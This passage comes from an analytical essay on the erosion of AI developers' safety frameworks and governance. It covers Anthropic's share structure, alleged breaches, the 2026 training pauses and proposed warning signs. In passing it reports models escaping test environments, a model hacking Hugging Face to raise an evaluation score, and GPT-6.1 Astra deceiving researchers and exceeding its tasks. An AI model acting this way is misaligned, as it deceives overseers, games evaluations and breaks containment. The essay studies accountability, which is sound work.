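| A | The public, the founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
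| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |

The single Class F share was new. It outvotes all the Class A shares combined, and Anthropic can issue any amount of new stock without diluting that share's voting power. The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Before the change, common shareholders elected two of these directors and investors holding preferred stock elected the third, so the founders gained control of a seat that outside investors had controlled. The trust kept its four seats, but one requires an additional approval, according to Zinner, so the trustees can fill only three of the seven seats on their own.

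The founders control the Class F votes only if a majority of them agree. Otherwise, those votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and the other shareholders can affect the outcome. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. After that, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt by shareholders to replace it.

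Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth around $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They can give it away without losing their say over the Class F share. A founder who keeps the pledge would gain less from a reckless launch than one who doesn't, but would still have about $4 billion in Anthropic stock.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to drop their social commitments over time. This is broader than Hacker's "drift" because it includes changes in a company's conduct as well as in the effect of its rules.

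Their model works through takeovers. Suppose a company spends money to keep a river clean, and its shares trade at $100. A bidder who plans to pollute the river can afford to offer $108. A shareholder who could decide the matter alone might turn down the extra $8 to save the river. But if there are a million shareholders, each knows that refusing would mean losing $8 and would almost certainly not save the river, so most of them sell. Directors who want to keep their jobs can foresee this, so they start polluting before any bidder appears, without anyone voting on the change. Many directors also believe that the law obliges them to maximise the share price, which leads to the same result even without the threat of a takeover.

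Hart and Zingales suggest remedies such as binding charter provisions, shares with unequal votes, and boards like those of charitable foundations, all of which take power from ordinary shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic used versions of them, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that this solved the wrong problem. In its account, the greater pressure in an AI company comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who also have a large stake in future profits. Skilled staff are scarce and can leave together, and suppliers provide the chips and data centres that the company cannot operate without. The events of November 2023 at OpenAI fit this description closely, since Microsoft was both an investor in the company and its supplier, and no ordinary shareholder vote took place.

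Anthropic's finances show how strong the dependence can become. The company had $895.4 billion of computing commitments and third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Zinner reports that Anthropic must pay about $70.7 billion under its contracts by the end of September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the same rate. In 2023 the company promised to stay able to afford a pause, and each new contract makes that promise harder to keep, even if nobody repeals it.

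Some of the contracts also reward growth directly. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash as rent for its chips. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during a period of breach. These suppliers do not need a vote to influence Anthropic if the company would lose its financing by slowing down. Zinner cautions that having such rights does not mean any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

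### How added structures can protect a mission

The reply to this argument is that a company without such structures would have to deal with the same staff, suppliers and debts, and with its shareholders too. Amazon holds about 14.6% of Anthropic and Google about 13.4%. In an ordinary company they would be among the most powerful voters, but their Class N shares give them no vote on general matters. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought $26 billion of stock alongside the public offering on the same terms. No hostile bidder can win control by buying shares on the market, so the process that Hart and Zingales described cannot start. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the founders' extra votes are meant to provide insulation from outside shareholders.

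Public investors may also make Anthropic less dependent on its suppliers. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, more than all the commitments due in the following year. That money could pay for a pause of some months, which would have been much harder to finance with loans from companies that profit when Anthropic uses more chips. But shareholders without effective votes can still sell, and a falling share price makes employees poorer. Employees are among the people who can override the trust.

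Older foundation-owned companies, which are more common in Europe, offer some support for this view. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reviews research that found them fairly profitable and suggested that they could resist short-term profit motives. They seem to keep to their purpose best when the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers and think of themselves as the company's owners. OpenAI has little of this separation because its boards overlap. Anthropic's trustees are separate, but they serve one-year terms and often leave, so they may never come to feel like owners. Most of the older companies also needed far less capital than AI developers do.

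The founders' share has a different weakness. It shields the founders' decisions from investors, even a decision to weaken the safety framework. It therefore protects the mission only as long as the founders remain committed to it.

### Telling protection from drift

The timing of these changes does little to show whether they reflect amoral drift or protect the mission. In either case, a company would add structures when new money arrives, whether to please the investors or to contain them. Who gained power each time is more useful evidence. Under amoral drift, suppliers, staff or managers should gain power at the expense of the body that guards the mission. If the structures are protective, that body should keep its powers or gain new ones. OpenAI's charity lost practical control in 2023 and recovered some of it on paper in 2025. When Anthropic listed in 2026, investors lost a seat, the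 trust kept its four seats, and the founders gained the most.

Decisions that require sacrifice seem like better evidence. In a public reply to the safety advocate Nathan Calvin in October 2026, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Dario Amodei cited as examples Anthropic's support for California's AI safety law, strict filtering of biological questions, a delayed model release and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's own list included the computing deals, the removal of the promise to pause, and a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on the internal use of models. Amodei defended the last two as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were real but suspects that other considerations left the company little choice in several cases.

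Both lists consist of things that Anthropic's management chose to do. They are evidence of what the founders care about, but they can't show whether the trust would restrain them. Evidence of restraint would require a case in which directors chosen by the trust, or OpenAI's safety committee, stopped something the chief executive wanted and the decision survived the reaction of staff and investors. A lack of such cases proves little by itself, since a chief executive who expects a refusal may never make the request. Published minutes, or even a count of the proposals a committee had sent back, would help to distinguish a board that managers respect from one that never objects.

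The record of policy revisions is some evidence against the view that special governance structures protect a developer's mission. In Zhu's figures, the three revisions with the largest share of weakened commitments came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers with such structures. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, which are or belong to ordinary listed companies, had lower shares. The comparison is not a fair test, because Anthropic and OpenAI had promised more to begin with, but it does show that a charity's control and a trust's advice did not prevent large rewrites.

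While Anthropic's seven founders remain, it is hard to tell whether the company keeps a costly commitment because the trust would insist on it or because the founders still believe in it. Their departure would separate these two influences. Once the founders' special share has lapsed, the trust will have the largest say in electing the board, and the company's managers may by then be people who joined long after the first safety policy was written.

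## What companies did when commitments were tested

A framework's wording and a company's governance matter only if they change what the company does. Since 2024, several developers have faced situations where keeping a published commitment would have been inconvenient, and some have also held back models when no published rule clearly required it.

### A late test and a longer deadline

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to evaluate its models every three months. When Anthropic published version 2.0 in October 2024, it also reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four shortfalls. The best known was that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, a delay it said had let staff draw out the model's abilities better. The new policy extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush.

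The evaluations overran the interval by about 3%, and Anthropic responded by doubling the interval. This resembles normalization of deviance, except that Anthropic recorded the overrun as a lapse and told the public, while NASA's engineers never thought of their decisions as breaking a rule.

The other three shortfalls concerned the tests themselves:

- Staff replaced the tasks that the policy listed for testing autonomy without amending the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
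- Some evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one area, staff had not designed the tests to establish the safety buffer that the policy mentioned, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

The missing techniques were probably the most serious shortfall, because a test that does not draw out a model's abilities can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic thought this unlikely and judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It responded to the missing techniques by tracking such gaps. In the other three cases, it changed or clarified the policy in a way that accommodated what staff had done. It concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance.

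Outsiders would almost certainly not have found out about a three-day delay, so Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting it. Ranking companies by the breaches they admit would also reward those that admit nothing. But a company's account of its own failures may need correcting. Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms, which Mowshowitz reproduces, includes a letter to Congress in which Anthropic attributed incidents of Claude hacking outsiders to a "misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later backed away from this explanation, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

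### Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

In February 2026, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was in force. Its AI R&D-4 threshold covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed the threshold, the company had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks of the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend and explained what the company had done about them.

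On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of the model carrying out sabotage. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

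The finding conflicts somewhat with the policy's burden of proof. Staff had to show that a model was safely below a threshold, so growing doubt should have counted in favour of declaring the threshold crossed. Anthropic may still have had enough evidence, since ruling out a threshold can become harder without becoming impossible. The decision also mattered less because Anthropic published the sabotage report, which covered much of what an affirmative case would have covered. Outsiders could read the company's reasoning in the report, but they could not repeat the subjective assessments behind the decision.

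Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to the Midas Project. He does not believe that Anthropic gave in and made unreasonable calls. His admission is valuable because he was close to the decisions and generally defends the company. But he had a reason to stress the pressure, because it supported his argument for removing the automatic penalty.

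On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, which meant the model had crossed the company's highest threshold. OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) described the launch as part of a rapid series of releases. The rating shows that companies don't always deny crossing a strict threshold. But OpenAI could end the halt its framework required at that level by writing the missing safeguard standard itself, so the admission restricted the company less than the framework's wording suggests.

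### Alleged breaches

In 2026, the Midas Project collected cases in which it believed companies had evaded, ignored or changed their rules. Three are allegations that a company released a model without doing what its framework required.

| Company | Commitment | Release | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards against misalignment for models with High cybersecurity ability | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026, the first model rated High in this area | The wording was ambiguous and meant to cover only models that can also act autonomously for long periods |
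| Google | New evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance" | Updated Deep Think mode, February 2026, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro | Existing evaluations applied; later, it had also run additional ones |
| xAI | No deployment if a model lies more than half the time on the MASK test | Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025, which scored 71.9% | The limit did not apply to a model designed for coding |

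The case against xAI is the clearest, because it published a numerical limit and one week later released a model that scored well above it. Its defence would be good if the framework had exempted coding models. Otherwise, exempting one is odd, since coding models often act on a user's computer with little supervision. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just within the limit. It has since dropped the number, so nobody could accuse it of exceeding the limit with a newer model.

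The dispute with OpenAI is about what the framework means. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that these might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards depended on long-range autonomy, which the company said it had no robust way to evaluate. This is a good example of conversion, since OpenAI narrowed a rule's meaning when it first applied to a product.

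Google's case is harder to settle. The company told the Midas Project that the new Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, but a week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project suspects that users had been using the new model all week. Deep Think's scores do not prove this, because it uses more computing power per answer than the ordinary model. Google's commitment depended on how much performance improved, regardless of which model produced the improvement. Google may have kept its promise to evaluate if it ran additional evaluations, but outsiders could not check because they had only the older model's evaluations.

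The Midas Project's fourth case concerns Anthropic, but it isn't a breach in the same sense. Anthropic endorsed California's AI safety law, then published a separate compliance framework just before the law took effect. The Midas Project objects that this framework defines risk levels without attaching binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed scaling policy remains voluntary. In his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei said Anthropic had argued for a stronger law than the one that passed. The company may therefore have wanted a stricter law for everyone while still keeping as much discretion as it could under the existing one.

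These cases do not show how often companies break their commitments, because the Midas Project looks for violations and does not count releases that followed the rules. The companies involved made the final decision, because no independent body could resolve the disagreement before a model's release.

### What staff can tell outsiders

The best known departures of 2026 were mostly protests about where AI development was heading, though employees can also see whether a team rushed a test or an executive ignored a warning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns. On the day the company's shares began trading, Coxon spoke at a protest outside its headquarters, where more than 100 people called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors.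 Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company, and some argued that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

A resignation of this kind is good evidence that someone with inside knowledge thought the danger serious enough to give up a job. It is much weaker evidence that the company broke a particular commitment, since Anthropic never promised in its policy to avoid automating AI research. Outsiders would have something to check if a former employee named a test that a team cut short and the launch that followed.

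These accounts are also hard to generalize from because the people who give them are self-selected. People who leave a company satisfied with its safety work seldom say so publicly, so critics are overrepresented in the public record. But employees who stay may keep similar worries to themselves because they own stock, have promised confidentiality or don't want to harm their colleagues. The first effect makes concern about safety look more common than it is, the second makes it look less common, and nobody outside the companies knows which effect is larger.

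Some employees have spoken out without leaving, which avoids part of the problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and that one of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration in AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Anthropic also has an internal channel for reporting breaches of its scaling policy, and in March 2026 it published an update that added more ways to report and let employees ask informally about possible violations. Such a channel could catch lapses that would not appear in any resignation letter, but outsiders benefit only if the company discloses what it finds.

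Staff may influence companies more by applying pressure than by providing evidence. Siddiqui writes that OpenAI's more cautious attitude in September 2026 followed resignations, warnings from former researchers and disclosures about AI agents escaping their test environments. At a company meeting, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers. Such pressure does not always favour caution, as the 2023 staff revolt showed.

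### Pauses and a shelved model in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed or cancelled several pieces of work. If safety commitments had simply eroded, one would expect developers to release each new model as soon as they could sell it.

| Reported | Company | What it held back | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI | Training of frontier models | An unreleased model escaped its test environment |
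| September | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models | A model got around safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not meet the company's safety standard |
| November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model, until at least January | Security and alignment needed to improve |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Systems for detecting misuse were not good enough |
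| November | Anthropic | Full internal use of one frontier model | The company was still testing it and strengthening controls |

OpenAI's pauses in training followed security failures. In July, one of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The September delay was the second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

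OpenAI had just said that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra when it paused in August, so it is hard to tell whether it stopped because the framework required it, because of the breach, or both. The pause may also have been a smaller sacrifice than it appears, because chips that are not training a model can serve customers. Siddiqui reports that by September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. There is no evidence that OpenAI paused in order to free up chips.

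OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of restraint, because the company gave up a product it was nearly ready to sell. It had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the plan after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). According to Gangwar's summary of the report, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks (*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the same day that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

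OpenAI's published rules give little idea of where that bar was. The most relevant rule is the one against unacceptable risk in its Frontier Governance Framework, which the company interprets itself. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* describes alignment testing as part of how the company deploys models internally, but that is current practice, which is easier to change than a framework. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. Outsiders can see that OpenAI withheld one model and released another about seven weeks later, but not whether it held both to the same standard.

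### Anthropic's pause after the pledge had gone

Anthropic announced two delays on 30 November, nine months after it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The six-week delay applied to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, according to the paragraph of Amodei's essay reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The delay to general release has no fixed length and will last until the company has improved its misuse classifiers, the systems that detect and block dangerous requests. News reports sometimes merged the two delays. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) applied the six weeks to the release of the latest model.

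Anthropic's policy evidently did not require the delay, since it requires one only if the company has a clear lead or its rivals are demonstrably careful. Amodei wrote that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which does not suggest a clear lead. The delay also went against the company's argument in June that a pause by one company would mostly hand leadership to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

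Outsiders cannot easily confirm that the pause changed anything. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking a pause after announcing it so publicly would be egregious, and that someone inside would expose it. That is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic faked the pause, but a weaker reason to doubt that it chose a convenient time for it, since employees might not consider that dishonest.

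Moving staff is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. CyberScoop reports that the company has also given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access". Evaluators with this access might be able to tell whether a pause is real. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a similar arrangement with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

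It is also unclear how much the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in such a close race. But a few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that pace, a company can stop pretraining for six weeks and still advance faster than it did a year earlier.

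The company's shares closed 15.9% higher that day. This is some evidence against an argument that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made in 2024, which the Midas Project cites. They predicted that companies would discard scaling policies once these became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduce returns. One day of trading can't refute this, and some buyers may have cared less about the delay than about weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

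### Restraint that rests on discretion

The delays of 2026 are strong evidence against the simplest version of the erosion argument, in which competition makes companies steadily more reckless. The claim that companies are hollowing out their commitments is narrower, because a company can weaken its commitments and still act cautiously if its leaders want to or if its staff and the public push it to.

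The difference matters when the company decides to resume. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy set fixed conditions for restarting training. In November 2026, Amodei wrote only that the delay might continue "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The company might set itself a very high standard, but if it restarts with the work half done, critics won't be able to say it broke a promise.

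Discretion arguably works better. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, even though its tracked capability thresholds would not have stopped a model merely for deceiving its testers. Anthropic could admit that its misuse classifiers were not good enough without triggering an automatic penalty, which would have given it a reason not to admit it. This supports Karnofsky's case against automatic penalties. The evidence would be stronger if, before it knew the result, either company had published the standard it applied.

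The circumstances also made restraint easier than it may be in future. Anthropic and OpenAI had both recently seen their models break into other organisations' systems. Voters had just shown their hostility to the industry in the midterm elections, and the two companies were slowing down at about the same time. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that both acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down, but neither had yet seen the other get far ahead.

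A harder test would come if a rival released a much stronger model in January, before Anthropic had finished its security work. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to wait. CyberScoop reads Amodei's essay as suggesting that the company will not stand by while competitors pass it.

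## Warning signs and how far they can be trusted

By the time a release tests a commitment, outsiders can do little about the result. They could do more if they knew earlier that the commitment was weakening.

Political scientists have had a similar problem with gradual change in general. Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, complained that scholars had developed the concepts of drift, conversion and layering without saying what evidence would distinguish one from another. They set out observable indicators for several of these processes and checked them against existing studies in political economy. Such a check can show whether an indicator identifies the right kind of change, but not whether the change did any harm.

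Comparing two versions of a safety commitment reveals layering, but detecting conversion or drift requires other evidence. Evidence of conversion has to come from how staff apply a word, for example in a release that went ahead under a surprising reading of it. Showing drift requires evidence that circumstances changed and that the unchanged rule now has a different effect.

### Seven signs

The signs in this table are a new proposal, drawn from edits that recur in the developers' revision histories. Nobody has validated them as a set.

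| Sign | Definition | How to check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions outnumber duties | A section has more clauses that excuse the developer than clauses that bind it | Count both kinds in each version, including footnotes | Experience turned up cases that the first draft ignored |
| Numbers become adjectives | A word like "substantial" replaces a figure, date or passing score | Look up every number from the old version in the new one | The number measured the wrong thing |
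| Named decision-makers become "appropriate" functions | The text no longer identifies who decides | List every named person and body, then look for each in the new version | The company reorganises often |
| A rule changes just before it would bind | The developer loosens a rule shortly before a release that would trigger it | Count the days between the change and the release | Staff understand a rule best when they first have to apply it |
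| Duties move to another document | A duty leaves the framework and survives elsewhere | Compare the wording, the legal force and who can amend it | A new law requires a separate document |
| Obligations come to depend on rivals | Whether a duty applies turns on what other developers have done | Try to apply the duty using facts about this developer alone | Refusing what a rival already offers may prevent little harm |
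| The list of exclusions grows | More models, people or threats fall outside the rules | List everything out of scope in each version, including in definitions | The first version covered things that posed no real danger |

An exception excuses a developer from a duty that would otherwise apply, as when a committee may waive a test, whereas an exclusion means the duty never applied, as when a framework does not cover small models. The number of exceptions is a crude measure because one broad exception can undo a duty while ten narrow ones may hardly matter, so a rise in the number is more informative than the total.

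The list omits the most familiar sign, a change from "will" to "may", which is still worth checking for. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had promised in February 2025 to notify law enforcement "immediately" and by August said only that it "may notify" them. But most of the material changes in Zhu's collection are changes of scope, actor and consequence, which someone who looked only at the verbs would miss.

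### When the innocent explanation is plausible

Companies can often justify removing a number from a safety commitment. In 2024 the South Korean company Naver aimed to evaluate its AI systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. In 2026 it replaced this with separate criteria for context, use case and impact, and announced the change in a press release. Zhu coded the change as a weakening. The new criteria may track danger better, since the same model can be harmless in one use and risky in another. But outsiders have to rely on Naver's judgement of impact, while they could see for themselves when a quarter had passed. When a company removes a number, it helps to ask whether it added something else that outsiders can check.

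Changes to named decision-makers are harder to find, because companies seldom describe governance changes clearly. Zhu sorted commitments into nine subjects, and governance had the most material changes and the highest rate of silent changes, at 78% on a strict reading that counts partly announced changes as silent. The lowest rate was 46%, for changes to what a company evaluates. Zhu did not test whether the differences between subjects could be due to chance, so the ranking is only rough. Still, a reader who wants to know whether a committee has disappeared would do better to compare the texts themselves than to rely on company announcements.

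A duty may lose detail when it moves to another document. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for plans that were expected to include independent validation of its threat models, sample-based audits of its security controls, and tests by renowned expert attackers. Zhu traced these to Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which says that the company's security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". The duty still exists, but a much weaker programme would now satisfy it. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of the compliance framework from the site that hosts it, so readers can see the company's list of changes but cannot check it against the old texts.

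A new law is a good reason to have a second document, but it matters which one outsiders use to judge the company. The Midas Project argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with this framework because the company designed it to be easy to meet.

A single word can make a developer's safety commitments depend on its rivals. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely" make a threat possible, and Google DeepMind compared its models with "widely available" ones. Nobody can apply either rule without knowing what other models can do. Stelling and colleagues also cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which noted that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Informed readers disagree about how alarming it is when developers revise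 their commitments to take account of competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split over OpenAI's April 2025 update, which contained its competitor clause, and that several commended the company for publishing it.

### Changes made at the last minute

Timing looks like the most damning of the seven signs, but it may have an innocent explanation. Greenblatt (2024), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, a running page of short posts, objected in May 2025 to Anthropic's decision to exclude more insiders from its security standard eight days before the standard took effect. Greenblatt suspected that the company had not met the old standard, because it otherwise had little reason to lower it. But Greenblatt also described ways Anthropic could have complied throughout, such as temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up.

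Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that people often understand a risk better as the decision approaches, so an unbiased company would sometimes conclude at a late stage that a lower standard was enough. Greenblatt accepted that a reasonable company might do this occasionally. But safety policies are useful partly because outsiders can criticise them in advance, and a late change leaves no time for that. Greenblatt proposed treating such changes as "somewhat bad" by default, particularly when the company gives no satisfactory explanation.

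This default seems right because it doesn't require outsiders to guess the company's motives. The company knows why it acted when it did and can say so. Anthropic explained that it had not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards and was applying them as a precaution. That is some evidence that the company wasn't trying to avoid the safeguards, although its policy required them unless it could show that the model was safely below the threshold.

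When releases are frequent, some framework revisions will also fall shortly before one by chance. If a company releases a major model every 60 days and revises its framework on random dates, about 23% of its revisions will fall within the two weeks before a release (14 ÷ 60). If it releases a model every 30 days, the figure is 47%. A short gap between a revision and a release is therefore weak evidence that the two are connected, unless the release would have triggered the rule that changed.

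### How much silence adds

Many people would add an eighth sign, a change that the company's own account of a revision leaves out. We can test this sign with Zhu's counts, which cover 241 changes to existing commitments in revisions that came with an account. "Silent" again has its strict meaning.

| Changes | Weakened | Strengthened | Share weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 187 | 54 | 78% |
| Silent | 130 | 28 | 82% |
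| Clearly announced | 57 | 26 | 69% |

Knowing that a change was silent helps only a little in predicting whether it weakened a commitment. Overall, 78% of changes weakened a commitment, compared with 82% of silent changes. The figure for silent changes falls to 79% on the lenient reading, which counts only changes the company did not mention at all.

A company's failure to announce a change is therefore a poor warning sign. A reader who treated every unannounced change as a weakening would be wrong about 28 of 158 and would miss the 57 weakenings that companies announced. Treating every change as a weakening would miss none and would be wrong only slightly more often, 22% of the time instead of 18%.

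The high base rate is only part of the problem. If weakenings and strengthenings were equally common, and 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings still went unannounced, an unannounced change would be a weakening about 57% of the time (70 ÷ (70 + 52)), barely better than chance. In its first major revision, Anthropic left a larger share of strengthenings than of weakenings unannounced, so silence was evidence of a strengthening.

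Silence is still worth recording for another reason. People cannot object to a change they have not heard about, whichever way it goes.

### Comparing with the first version

Most readers compare a new framework only with the one it replaced, which can make a long decline look like a series of small adjustments. For example, if a developer's first framework required outside testing in 1,000 situations and each of five revisions removed 10% of those remaining, the last version would require it in about 590.

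| Version | Situations covered | Kept from previous version | Kept from first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | – | – |
| After 1 revision | 900 | 90% | 90% |
| After 2 | 810 | 90% | 81% |
| After 3 | 729 | 90% | 73% |
| After 4 | 656 | 90% | 66% |
| After 5 | 590 | 90% | 59% |

Each revision removes at most a tenth of what was left, but together they remove 41% of the original duty. Zhu makes the related point that auditors who work only from the current text accept every earlier silent change as part of their baseline.

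When Claude Opus 4 came out, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared the release with Anthropic's policy of September 2023 and concluded that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. Obsolete later clarified that Anthropic's version history did not highlight the change to its original commitment on level 4, but that a redline linked from that page discussed it. The comparison had found a real change, but judging how openly Anthropic had made it took a more thorough search.

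Real duties rarely come with a count of the situations they cover. A proposed practical substitute is to take ten past releases and work out what each version of the framework would have required for them. If the first version would have required outside tests for all ten and the current one for only six, the comparison shows the loss and identifies the four models that would no longer have to be tested. People can then debate whether those four needed outside tests.

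That argument matters because the first version may have been poorly designed, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. If 41% of the original situations posed no danger, removing them did not reduce safety. Comparing a later version with the first shows how far a developer has moved, but judging whether the move was justified requires a reason for each change.

The first version of a policy can also be too low a baseline. Anthropic's 2023 policy had no AI research threshold. The company added one in 2024 and narrowed it in 2026, so a reader who compared the 2026 policy only with the 2023 one would see a gain and miss the narrowing. A careful reader would compare each duty with the strictest version of it that the company ever published.

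### Combining signs

Adding up the signs would exaggerate the evidence, because several can come from one decision. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dropped a number, replaced three named councils with an "appropriate" function, and let the company take rivals into account. Those are three signs, but they may all come from a decision to write a more general document.

Warning signs are more informative together when they rest on different kinds of evidence. Anthropic's change to its insider rule lengthened a list of exclusions and came eight days before the rule applied. The first sign comes from the rule's text and the second from its dates. A longer list does not make a late change more likely, so the timing is additional evidence.

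Any one sign on the list is reasonable grounds for asking the company to explain itself. The concern becomes serious when the duty now covers fewer cases, the company stood to benefit soon from the change, and its explanation relies on nothing it has learned since it wrote the old rule. Anthropic's insider change meets all three conditions. That justifies pressing for evidence but doesn't prove that Anthropic hollowed out the commitment, because the company's argument that the main dangers at this level do not come from theft may be correct.

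A false alarm is a sign that appears without the public losing any protection. OpenAI's exemption for quantised models is probably one, since it lengthens the list of exclusions but adds little risk.

Missed warnings may be a bigger problem than false alarms. Barkett and colleagues argue that staff can grow less careful while following every rule. If so, safety commitments can weaken without any change to their text. The safety standards for the 737 MAX did not change, so none of the seven signs would have appeared in them. The wording of the Glass-Steagall Act also stayed the same, but the Federal Reserve's published orders showed exclusions growing as it stopped counting some kinds of revenue. For AI developers, the nearest equivalent to those orders is the safety report that accompanies a new model. Anyone using the signs should read these reports as well as the framework, because they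 may show how a company interprets its own rules.

### Signs and outcomes

Zhu's data can be used to test whether silence is related to the direction of a change in the text. No one appears to have run a comparable test of whether the seven signs predict what developers later do, which is the outcome that matters most.

The few cases available give mixed results. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI, Google and xAI each released a model without following their frameworks. At OpenAI and Google, several signs had appeared in revisions months earlier. xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with vaguer wording about ten months after it released a model that exceeded the limit, too late for the change to serve as a warning. Anthropic's policy showed most of the same signs, but The Midas Project did not accuse it of such a release. OpenAI and Anthropic also held back models in 2026 after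 some of the heaviest weakening in Zhu's collection, so anyone who took the signs to predict reckless releases would have been wrong about those decisions.

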